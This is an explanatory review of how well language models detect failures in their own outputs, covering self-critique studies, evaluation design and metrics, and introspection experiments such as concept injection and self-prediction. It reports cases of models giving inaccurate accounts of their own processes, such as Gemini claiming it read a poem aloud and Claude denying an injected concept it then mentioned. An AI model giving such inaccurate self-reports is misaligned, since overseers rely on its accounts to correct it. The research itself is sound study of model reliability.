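# Which failures language models can and cannot identify in their own outputs

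## What a model has to go on when it checks its own output

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots run on these models, as do coding agents, which let a model edit files and run commands until it finishes a task. People often ask a model to check its own work. A developer asks whether its patch is correct, a student types "are you sure?", and many automated pipelines have the model review its draft before anyone reads it.

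Researchers have disagreed about how well models can correct their own output. In *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, a Communications of the ACM news article on the early studies, Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona recalled a common belief that models could correct their mistakes unaided. Ryo Kamoi of Penn State and his colleagues reviewed the literature and found that many reported successes came from tasks with an obvious answer, or from weak first prompts whose results were easy to improve. Kamoi identified detection as the bottleneck, since a model has to find an error before it can fix it. The errors it can find depend on the information it has.

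### How a model produces an answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer.", in which "beautiful" stays whole and "Leiden" splits into "Lei" and "den". The model receives a number for each token, not its letters, so it must have learned how a word is spelled.

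Each number selects a list of values, and the model passes these through several dozen layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results are called activations. A chatbot's user never sees them, but researchers who run a model themselves can record or alter them. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If the top two tokens score 2 and 1, the first is 2.7 times as likely as the second at T = 1, 7.4 times at T = 0.5 and only 1.6 times at T = 2. At T = 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Sampling is one reason identical requests can give different answers.

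A model's context window is the text it can refer to while it writes, including the answer so far. *Context windows*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, compares it to working memory and puts its size at up to a million tokens for recent Claude models. Van Duijn and colleagues stress that the model keeps nothing else from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because its software sends the whole conversation again with each call. Special markers show which turns came from the user and which from the model. If someone pastes in a paragraph the model wrote yesterday, it is marked as the user's text.

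In pretraining, developers first train a model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. In post-training, they then turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it on example dialogues, pushing it towards answers that people prefer, and rewarding it on problems where a program can verify the result. Many current models have also learned to write out reasoning before they answer.

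Whether a model can reread that reasoning later depends on the vendor. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for developers, OpenAI hides reasoning tokens and discards them between turns. Anthropic keeps them in context for its newer models and strips them for older ones. A model asked "why did you answer that?" may therefore no longer have that reasoning in its context.

### Three things one can ask of a model

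Self-critique means showing a model its finished text and asking whether anything is wrong with it. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested a very simple form of this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, some 7,200 trivia questions, and it got 75.5 percent right. They then showed it each of its answers and asked, yes or no, whether the answer was correct. It confirmed 98 percent of its correct answers and also 68 percent of its wrong ones. On those figures, roughly five out of six answers it rejected were wrong. A "yes" was much less useful, raising the chance that an answer was right from about 76 percent to about 82.

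In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to predict, before starting a task, how many tokens they would use. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39 (1 would be perfect), and every model tended to underestimate.

A self-report is a model's description of its own states, habits, abilities or reasons. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, and the last included the claim that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it has no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan think such accounts mostly mimic the many accounts by human writers in the training data.

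### Where the evidence of a failure lies

Sometimes the text contains everything needed to spot a failure. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives the example of a model that has just answered 3 when asked for 1 + 1, which any reader who can add could recognize as wrong.

A wrong answer to a trivia question is harder to identify, because a wrong name looks just like a right one. If the model was guessing, its activations may show it. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the activations at the line break after each answer, before the model was asked to check it, and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. Given two random wrong answers, one that the model later rejected and one that it didn't, the probe picked out the rejected one 96% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best combination of outward signals, including the model's stated confidence, did so 72% of the time.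 In the same kind of comparison, the probe picked out the wrong answers that the model would replace with right ones only 61% of the time, and the outward signals did no better than chance.

Activations also matter because a different model reading the same words does not have them. Within a conversation, software normally stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens, and the model uses them as it writes later ones. If these results help a model judge its own output, the model has what philosophers call privileged access, and its check adds something that an outsider's does not. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that only an advantage of this kind should count as introspection.

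A model may also have learned relevant facts about AI models during training. Suppose a developer has left the temperature too high for factual work. The model can't access the setting directly, as Comșa and Shanahan point out, but its training data probably explains what temperature does and includes samples of erratic text that the model can compare with its own output. This comparison can easily mislead the model, though. Song and colleagues had four GPT and Gemini models write a factual, a plain or a "crazy" sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They judged their own temperature no better than one another's, and no better than chance in either case.

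A model's training can also mislead it about itself. The forum comment *A null hypothesis for explaining LLM pathologies* suggests that models act by default as if they had good eyesight and a memory that lasts from one day to the next, because nearly all training text comes from people who have both.

Finally, the evidence may exist only outside the model. An oversized bill is the clearest example. Anthropic returns the token count for each request to the program that called the model, and only two of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, automatically receive a running total. Even with a running total, a model couldn't tell from the transcript of one run that another would have cost half as much. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent four times on the same problem, the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty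 times as much. A model also lacks the evidence to detect that a table runs off the edge of the page once a browser displays it, or that an answer would have come out differently on a second try. *TokenCast* (2026) forecasts an agent's remaining cost from data logged during the run, without involving the model.

Evidence can move between these places. Anthropic's running total puts part of the bill in the text, and a developer can add a screenshot or the answer from a second run. Stripping out old reasoning removes evidence from the text. So whether a model has a chance of catching a failure depends partly on how someone has set it up.

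### Why a failure goes unreported

When a model reviews faulty work and says it looks fine, there are at least three possible explanations, and a reader cannot distinguish between them from the reply alone.

A model may lack the information it needs to detect a failure. Without usage figures, it cannot detect that it has exceeded its budget, and if it never learned a fact, it cannot recognise a wrong version of it. Asking it to check again, or asking more sternly, does not provide the missing information.

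A model may be able to detect an error in its output and still not do so. Tsui tested this by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, which the model then continued, and keeping everything else identical. To measure the gap, Tsui divides the rate at which the model reaches the right answer when the error is its own by the rate when the error is the user's, then subtracts the result from 1. A model that recovers from 80 percent of the user's errors and 20 percent of its own would score 75 percent. Across 14 open models that do not write out reasoning first, the average was 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the gap by 89 percent, so the models already had much of the ability but were not using it. Tsui traces the problem to post-training data. The typical example in ordinary datasets contains no self-correction words, while the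 typical example in two large datasets written by reasoning models contains 30 to 170.

These errors were planted, and chosen so that the models had the knowledge to fix them. When Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4 to 11 percent. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or presenting the errors as someone else's may not have been enough to get them to use it.

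Third, the model may register the failure internally without its output reflecting this. The clearest demonstration involves an artificial disturbance, not an ordinary mistake. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a method called concept injection. They added the activation pattern for a concept such as bread or death while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the first turn of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The probability of a "yes" was 0.3 percent with an injection and 0.2 percent without one. But when they translated the activations of intermediate layers into words, they found a signal towards "yes" that appeared well before the output and faded in the last two or three layers. After the model had read a document explaining how such detection could work, the probability of "yes"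 rose to 39.9 percent with an injection, compared with 0.8 percent without one.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in the early steps of arithmetic problems and trained probes on the activations of small open models. The probes distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.98. The models' stated confidence was no help, since it took only two values, with indistinguishable error rates. But the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. Researchers fit probes to labelled examples, so a probe's success means that the information is present, which does not necessarily mean that the model has "noticed" the error in a way that could lead it to report it. In practice, it is hard to separate failures a model could detect from those it has already detected.

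### Two accounts of where the blind spots fall

A blind spot, in the broad sense, is a kind of failure that a model misses in its own output but an outside test finds. (Tsui uses the term only for the gap between the model's errors and the user's.) One proposal is that blind spots cluster around tokenization, formatting, cost and determinism (whether the same request gives the same result each time). The idea has some appeal because all four concern the machinery that handles the text, and a model might well be poor at judging that machinery even if it is good at judging what a text means.

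The rival proposal is that a model's ability to identify its own errors depends little on the subject and mainly on the evidence it has. On this view, a model will miss an error it has no evidence of, whether the error concerns a bill or a historical date, but has a fair chance of catching one when the evidence is available to it.

Models may miss a failure because it is technical or because the evidence for it is outside the text. Many failures fit both explanations, including those that show up only in bills or repeated runs. Formatting separates the explanations better, because a missing bracket in a data file is visible in the text, while an overflowing table appears only on the displayed page. If models have trouble with formatting itself, they should miss both, but if the location of the evidence matters, they should catch the bracket much more often. Developers can run a similar test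 for cost by putting the usage figures into the context and checking whether the model still misses the problem. A confident error about an obscure fact is not a technical failure, but it should be among the hardest to catch if the location of the evidence is what matters.

Both explanations have trouble with Tsui's sum. It has nothing to do with formatting or cost, and the evidence needed to check it is visible, yet models don't correct the error when it appears in their own turn. The evidence account would at least have to add something about roles and post-training. The forum comment's explanation, that models assume human abilities they lack, would fit trouble with spelling, since people can see letters. It also predicts that such failures disappear one domain at a time, as developers train for each. It does not explain why a model that can correct a user's addition does not correct its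 own.

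## How to test whether a model can identify a given failure

A model's approval of one wrong answer is weak evidence of what it can detect in general. To choose between the two accounts of blind spots, a tester needs results that are comparable across failures as different as a wrong date, a miscounted letter and an overspent budget. The same procedure can produce them for any failure. The tester defines the failure, collects faulty and sound examples, shows them to the model, asks about them, scores the replies, repeats the test, and gives another model the same task.

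### Defining the failure and collecting examples

The definition of the failure has to let something other than the model decide each case. For example, "the code fails the project's tests" is a usable definition, unlike "the code is poor". A program is the cheapest and most consistent way to check outputs, but it may measure something narrower than the tester cares about. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn word problems into equations and code for optimisation software. Earlier researchers mostly checked whether the code produced the right final value. Of the outputs that passed this check, up to 31 percent, depending on the model, still misrepresented the problem, for example by leaving out a rule that didn't affect the answer.

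A grading program can also be too strict. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, audited a system in which GPT-5.1 answers questions by querying a database. When they required results to match the answer key exactly, 54 percent of the answers counted as correct, partly because the rule rejected 0.83 where the key had 83%. They then had GPT-5.4 grade the answers against the key, and it marked 73 percent correct. After they rebuilt the grader, it marked 83 percent of the same answers correct.

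A model used as the grader may also share the fault of the model under test. If both miss an error, the output is scored as sound, and the tested model gets credit for not flagging it. The best protection is for people to label a sample without seeing either model's verdict. Venkat and Anjali had two people do this for ten answers. Both agreed with the grader every time, but ten answers are too few to establish much. Published labels need checking too. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), which concerns the translation of mathematics into a language that proof software can check, reports that a numerical check flagged 41 statements labelled correct in one dataset, and that all 41 had real defects.

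A test needs correct outputs as well as faulty ones. Panda (2026), in *FinVerBench*, took the accounts of 43 large companies, changed one figure in some copies, and asked models whether the accounts were consistent. Seven of the fourteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged all 62 altered accounts and all 43 unaltered ones. They would have scored perfectly on a test with only altered accounts. Accuracy can also mislead when most of the accounts are faulty. In Panda's full collection, 97.8 percent of the accounts contain an error, so a program that always answers "error" is 97.8 percent accurate.

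Panda also excluded cases in which the altered figure did not appear in the text given to the models. No reader could have found those errors, so including them would have confused missing information with an inability to identify errors.

### Planted or natural errors

Planting errors takes little effort. The tester knows exactly what is wrong and where, and can keep everything else the same. But a model that catches planted errors may still miss the ones it makes itself.

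Venkat and Anjali audited a database system that runs several checks on each answer, some by program and some by a reviewer model, and withholds answers that score too low. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. For the four kinds that the reviewer model was supposed to catch, the system withheld 70 to 90 percent of the answers. It withheld 44 percent of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 had actually produced.

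The contrast between planted and real errors is sharper when we also count how often the system withheld sound answers. It withheld 33 to 42 percent of the sound answers before anyone planted errors in them, and planting errors raised that rate by 37 to 48 percentage points. Among the real outputs, it withheld 44 percent of the wrong answers and 36 percent of the correct ones, a difference of only 8 points.

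A model that recognizes planted errors may still miss natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models on worked problems containing planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They then had the models continue from new planted errors and from natural errors, which a version trained without planted errors had made unprompted. On Sudoku, a Qwen model recognized 94 percent of the planted errors but only 8 percent of the natural ones. On multiplication, recognition fell from 83 percent to 20 percent for a Gemma model and from 100 percent to 78 percent for Qwen. The researchers also checked whether the planted errors were of the wrong kind, and found that on multiplication the planting program could reproduce at least 95 percent of the natural errors exactly.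 They conclude that natural errors depend on their context in a way that planting did not capture.

Planted errors can also contain clues that they were planted. Raising a figure of $532 million by half a percent produces $534.66 million, which stands out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4 caught every error in Panda's test, but only 79 percent after Panda rounded the altered figures. Testers can find such clues by reading the model's explanations, and can measure their effect by removing them and repeating the test.

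Natural errors take a lot of work to collect because someone has to find them. Li and colleagues collected 6,292 outputs from thirteen models and had experts label them all. They tested their checkers on these, on 1,266 outputs with planted errors, and on 484 that experts had confirmed were sound. The planted set shows which kinds of error a checker can locate, and the natural set shows how well it will work in use. A checker consisting of a single model call passed only 48 percent of the sound outputs, a weakness that neither of the other sets could have isolated.

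### Showing the text and asking about it

A tester has to separate the effect of who wrote a text from the effect of who appears to have written it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, varied these independently. In one experiment, models wrote patches for software bugs and rated each patch from 0 to 10, while the project's tests determined which patches worked. When the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, models rated a working patch above a broken one in about 99 percent of pairs. This fell to 89 percent when the model rated the patch in the same reply in which it wrote it, and to 92 percent when it did so in a later turn of the same conversation. Telling a model that it had written the text made little difference.

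The bias was much weaker, or absent, when the text placed in the model's turn came from another source. A model that reviews fixed examples well may therefore do worse on text it has just written, which is a problem for testers, who like fixed examples because they can reuse them for every model. Tsui did find a large gap with planted text, but in a test of whether models corrected an error as they continued writing, whereas Khullar and colleagues measured how models rated finished work.

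Whether the model should review its output in the same conversation or a new one depends on what the tester wants to know. A test meant to predict how well a coding agent will review its own work should have the agent write and review the code in one conversation. A new conversation is better for finding out whether the model can recognise the error at all. Running both tests shows how much the result depends on where the text appears.

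The wording of a prompt can itself cause errors. Panda's prompt gave models a checklist of sums to verify, but the simplified accounts left out some of the items needed to make the sums match. GPT-4.1 flagged Cisco's unaltered accounts because cash, receivables and inventory came to $18.2 billion while total current assets were $35.0 billion. Of the model's 41 false alarms, 39 involved a real but harmless discrepancy like this one. Panda suspects that the checklist encouraged them, though one model, MiniMax M2.5, flagged everything even without the checklist. A tester can detect such an effect by trying a second wording and comparing the results on sound outputs.

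It also helps to ask where the error is, because a bare "yes, there is an error" doesn't show whether the checker has identified it correctly. On Li and colleagues' set of planted errors, the single-call checker named the right broad category of error in its first complaint 72 percent of the time, but the exact type only 34 percent.

### Scoring the replies

Suppose a model reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty.

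| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Model does not flag it | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures summarise the table:

- The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the model flags: 70/100, or 70 percent.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags: 180/900, or 20 percent.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 70/250, or 28 percent.
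- Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of sound outputs that it leaves alone: (0.70 + 0.80)/2, or 0.75.

Ordinary accuracy is 79 percent here, lower than the 90 percent a model would get by never flagging anything. A model that never flags anything, flags everything or guesses at random gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

Precision changes with the share of faulty outputs, even when the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. If half of the 1,000 outputs were faulty, precision would be 78 percent. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for this reason. They also show that an imperfect checker shrinks the measured differences between systems. If a share x of a system's outputs is faulty, a checker with hit rate h and false-alarm rate f flags a share hx + f(1 − x). In the example, the checker flags 25 percent of the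 outputs, although only 10 percent are faulty. For a second system with 20 percent faulty outputs, it would flag 30 percent. The measured difference is five points instead of ten because the checker multiplies every difference by h − f, which is 0.5 here. This quantity, called Youden's J, carries the same information as balanced accuracy, which equals (J + 1)/2.

Someone who has to act on the flags still needs the precision. At 28 percent, a person opens between three and four flagged outputs for each real fault. Balanced accuracy also gives the two rates equal weight, which may not suit the task. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), a Qwen judge caught 87 percent of planted faults with a false-alarm rate of 53 percent, and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek R1 caught 43 percent with a false-alarm rate of 1.7. The second has the higher balanced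 accuracy, 0.71 against 0.67, but it misses more than half of the faults. If a missed fault is very costly, the first may be the better choice. (For models that state a probability and not a verdict, there are also measures of calibration, which compare the stated probabilities with how often the model is right.)

### Repeating the test and comparing models

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so a single pass can mislead. In the same optimisation study, DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 91.7 percent of the planted faults when asked once, with a false-alarm rate of 20.0 percent. A vote over five answers raised the share of faults caught to 93.2 percent and lowered the false-alarm rate to 11.7 percent. The test included only 60 sound models, so the lower rate amounts to five fewer false alarms. Voting also does not correct an error that the model makes every time.

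Small samples also leave the measured rates uncertain. Seventy hits out of 100 are compatible with a true hit rate of about 60 to 78 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on 43 sound accounts, but by Panda's calculation its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8 percent.

Suppose the 1,000 outputs in the example were the model's own, and a second model, shown the same text, flags 72 percent of the faulty ones with the same false-alarm rate of 20 percent. The first model has shown skill, since its balanced accuracy of 0.75 is well above chance. But it has not shown privileged access, because the second model did at least as well using only the text and general knowledge, without the first model's internal states. The second model's two-point lead is too small to mean anything on 100 faulty outputs, but the conclusion requires only that the first model did no better than the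 second.

The comparison can still mislead if the second model is more capable. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge both their own answers and each other's. Qwen judged both sets better than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. This advantage disappeared when the models had to predict success from the question alone. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen reached 78.2 percent on the same task.

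*Looking Inward* (2024) controls for differences in ability by having two models predict both their own behavior and each other's. If each model is the better predictor of its own behavior, greater ability in one model cannot explain both results.

A second problem is that agreement between models can hide privileged access. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that the models they compared were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones. On those questions, signs that one model will fail also predict that the other will, so an outside predictor does well without access to the first model's states. The researchers trained probes on each model's activations and scored them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5 percent on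 factual questions and none on mathematical ones. A tester who compares two models only on the full set of questions could miss an advantage of this size.

The two models should also have similar resources. Song and colleagues count a model's access to itself as privileged only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of compute or less.

### A test in which only the evidence changed

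The same measures can show what a reviewer model needs to see. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) used seven public datasets and kept the reviewer model, its instructions and the scoring the same. They changed only whether the reviewer saw the material that the output was supposed to be consistent with, such as the article behind a summary. The reviewers were not judging their own outputs, so the experiment tests the effect of evidence and does not test privileged access.

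In one case, someone wanted to know what people typically pay to build another storey onto their home. A system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not allow an estimate. The reviewer found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it saw only this reply. It flagged the reply when it also saw the passages, because one of them gave a price range per square foot.

| Material under review | Balanced accuracy without the source | With the source |
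|---|---|---|
| 1,100 factual claims (range over three reviewers) | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| News summaries | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Replies in dialogues | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| Summaries of long documents | 0.689 | 0.700 |

The three reviewers in the first row were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but their scores were almost the same without the source. The small gains in the last two rows show that a model may not be able to use the evidence it is given.

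On the news summaries, the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. Without the article, the reviewer flagged 93 percent of the faulty sentences but also 80 percent of the sound ones. With the article, it flagged only 31 percent of the sound sentences and slightly fewer of the faulty ones. A test with only faulty sentences would have suggested that the article made the reviewer worse.

Giving the reviewer more context did not always help. In question answering, the right passages lowered the number of false alarms per correct answer from 12.4 to 7.5, but passages from a different question raised it to 20.9. For news summaries, adding a correct human-written summary beside the article cut balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, apparently because the reviewer flagged true statements that this summary left out. A reference answer did improve the reviewer's judgments on questions with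 a single right answer.

Some of the other results depend on the scoring. When the reviewer wrote its complaints in free text, each one had to be matched against the errors that human annotators had marked. When a small model did the matching, giving the reviewer the source raised the hit rate from 65 percent to 91 percent. When a program looked only for overlap with quoted text, the rate was 95 percent without the source and 92 percent with it, because the reviewer without the source quoted so much that it often covered the errors by accident. The figures for the 1,100 claims avoid this problem because each claim has a simple label. Kumar and colleagues also recorded their predictions before the runs, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the bar they had set.

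In one analysis, they sorted 49 categories of error before scoring, according to how much of the evidence lay outside the output. The source tended to help more when more of the evidence was outside, with a rank correlation of 0.65. It raised the hit rate by 21 points on average when all the evidence was outside the output, and lowered it by 10 when all of it was inside. This fits the view that blind spots depend mostly on where the evidence is, although the categories came from translation, instruction following and factual text, and did not include cost or repeatability.

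Poor verdicts also made responses worse when a model acted on them. In a test of instruction following, the reviewer saw a response but not the instructions, and the model that had written the response revised it on the reviewer's advice. Kumar and colleagues scored the revisions with a program, because a second reviewer model might have shared the first one's errors and counted them as improvements. The share of requirements that the responses met fell from 84 percent to 70 percent. When the model was asked to revise without feedback, the share rose to 87 percent.

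## What introspection research predicts

Kumar and colleagues improved a reviewer's verdicts by adding the missing source to the text. When a model reviews its own work, its activations may contain further evidence, and introspection researchers study whether the model can use it.

According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some scholars closely link introspection in people to consciousness, while others think introspection is an illusion. Most research on introspection in language models sets consciousness aside and tests whether a model's description of its internal state depends on that state, or only on the text in its context and what people have written about minds.

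### Concept injection

Models can imitate human accounts of inner life, so Lindsey (2026) altered the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and checked whether their self-reports changed to match (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*).

To find a pattern of activations that stands for a concept, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words. The result is a vector, v, for that word. Lindsey then injected the concept by replacing the activations h at one layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

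Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one. On some trials the injection ran from the start of the question to the end of the reply, while control trials had no injection. Another model graded the replies, counting one as a success only if it was coherent, reported a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The detection had to come first because a model that has just written "amphitheaters" for no reason can infer from its own text that something is wrong.

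Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of injection trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. They reported no injections in 100 control trials. A report was therefore good evidence of an injection, but the lack of a report was only weak evidence against one. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model reports a fifth of those, 44 percent of the trials without a report still contain an injection.

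The model often failed to notice weak concept injections, and strong ones dominated its reply. When "vegetables" was injected at high strength, it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes the model denied detecting an injected concept even though the concept appeared in its reply. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it reported no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

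Telling the model that there was something inside to look for also helped a great deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 42 percent of trials with an injection and 20 percent without, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept. A model reviewing its own code is closer to this situation, since nobody has given it that hint.

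### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey treats a self-report as evidence of introspection only if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is true. A model fails this when it claims knowledge it does not have.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, and would change if the state did. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to is accurate, but it hasn't inspected anything.
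- Internality: the influence runs inside the model and not through text it has already written. A model that notices its own obsession after several sentences about bread has only read its output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the fact that it is in this state before or while it reports it. If an injection merely makes "love" the likeliest way to finish "I am thinking about", the answer does not qualify.

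Ordinary self-critique can work without internality, since the model can reread its answer.

The injections test grounding directly, and the rule about the order of the reply addresses internality. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. Saying that a thought is present seems to require a step beyond naming the concept. To check whether the injection simply made the model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The number of yeses did not rise. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed a detection only so that it could talk about the concept, by inviting it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded on 18 percent of 50 trials.

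### Telling its own words from words put in its mouth

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to checking an output. A developer can write part of a model's reply for it, which is called prefilling. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled the reply with a random word such as "bread". The next turn asked whether the model had meant to say that word. Models typically replied that the word was an accident.

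Lindsey then repeated the test with the concept "bread" injected while the model read the sentence, before the prefilled reply. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. Neither injecting an unrelated concept nor injecting "bread" after the reply produced the same drop. The model seems to compare the word in its turn with the reply its earlier activations were preparing.

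This might explain why Khullar and colleagues found little or no self-attribution bias when the model had not written the text in its own turn. But it would not help a model catch most natural errors. When a model confidently gets a date wrong, its earlier activations already favored that date, so comparing the two reveals no mismatch.

The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the model, at a different layer from the one where detection worked best. Lindsey concludes that the model uses several mechanisms in different contexts. Success on one introspective task is therefore weak evidence that a model will succeed on another.

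### What open models detect

Only Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude, so most follow-up studies use open models. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a Qwen model detected injected concepts far more often after reading a document about introspection, but results from their other prompts make this harder to interpret. Balanced accuracy was 70 percent when the prompt accurately described the injection and included the document, but 84 percent when it asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient and included meaningless filler text. Falsely telling the model that they had retrained it worked about as well as the true description, so the model apparently could not tell what they had done to it.

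The same document had opposite effects on two larger models. Qwen2.5-72B rose to 89 percent with it, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 75 percent to 38, which is worse than guessing. A single prompt can therefore make a model look much better or worse at introspection than it does under other conditions.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, and read its answer from the activations in a layer near the end. With the best prompt, the answer was correct 99.9 percent of the time for "programming" and 89 percent for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". The answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9).

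Naming a concept without a list seems to be harder. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment and found that models could detect an anomaly but not reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses included "apple". Similarly, Lindsey found that when a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals reported thoughts that nobody had injected, its most common answers were "apple" and "elephant". Experiments on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B suggest that it can detect the strength of an injection but not its source.

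Size alone does not give a model the ability to detect injections. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a forum post, reports no successes in 400 trials on one of the largest open models. Lindsey's criterion may have been too strict to reveal a partial ability, because a model that detects an anomaly but can't name it scores zero. Lindsey's own results suggest that post-training matters, because Claude models with only pretraining raised many false alarms and showed no net ability to detect injections.

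### Can models predict themselves?

Injections are artificial, and a developer is more likely to want a model to predict what it will answer or whether it will succeed. *Looking Inward* trained models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character, without first writing the answer. It trained a second group of models to predict the same properties from records of the first models' answers. The first models predicted their own behaviour better than the second group did.

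The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, without teaching it any new predictions about itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35 percent of the time on average and its old behaviour 22 percent. If it had memorized a description of itself, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this is privileged access but point out that the model may be simulating its answer. It could process the question as if someone had really asked it, then describe the result, without monitoring its own states. The distinction may not matter for a practical forecast, but simulation has limits. It might help a model predict the first word of a reply, but it probably couldn't help it predict the length of a coding session that depends on files it hasn't opened.

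In Introspect-Bench, a set of introspection tests, models also predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). If models had no real advantage, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about once in 48 experiments. The p-value does not show how large the advantage was.

On grammar, however, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* compares models' answers about sentences with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences, and finds no special access to their own knowledge. As Lindsey summarizes the argument, a model predicts another model better when the two are more alike, and predicting itself gives it no advantage beyond that similarity. So when a model identifies failures in its own output better than an outside reviewer does, a tester should repeat the comparison with a similar model as the reviewer,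 such as another version of the same model. Under Song and colleagues' standard, that reviewer should use no more computing power than the model that wrote the output.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (autumn 2026) tested whether self-reports and behaviour have the same internal causes. They applied identical changes to the activations of four open models while the models answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. Results were broadly similar across nine methods of finding a direction to push the activations. The directions that changed what the models said were largely separate from those that changed what they did. A model could then describe itself as cautious for reasons that have little to do with how it behaves. This does not contradict the results on predicting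 single answers, because a questionnaire concerns a general disposition and gives the model no particular answer to simulate.

### The sceptics' explanations

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection: privileged access and second-order computation, in which the model represents its internal states as its own. They illustrate the difference with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect injections reliably without representing the activations as the model's own states.

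They argue that some well-known experiments don't meet even the condition on access. In one, Ji-An and colleagues trained a probe on a model's activations as it read short descriptions of behaviour, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". They then sorted the descriptions into two groups by the probe's output, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, but it could have done so without consulting its activations, because the groups largely followed right and wrong, which any reader could infer from the text.

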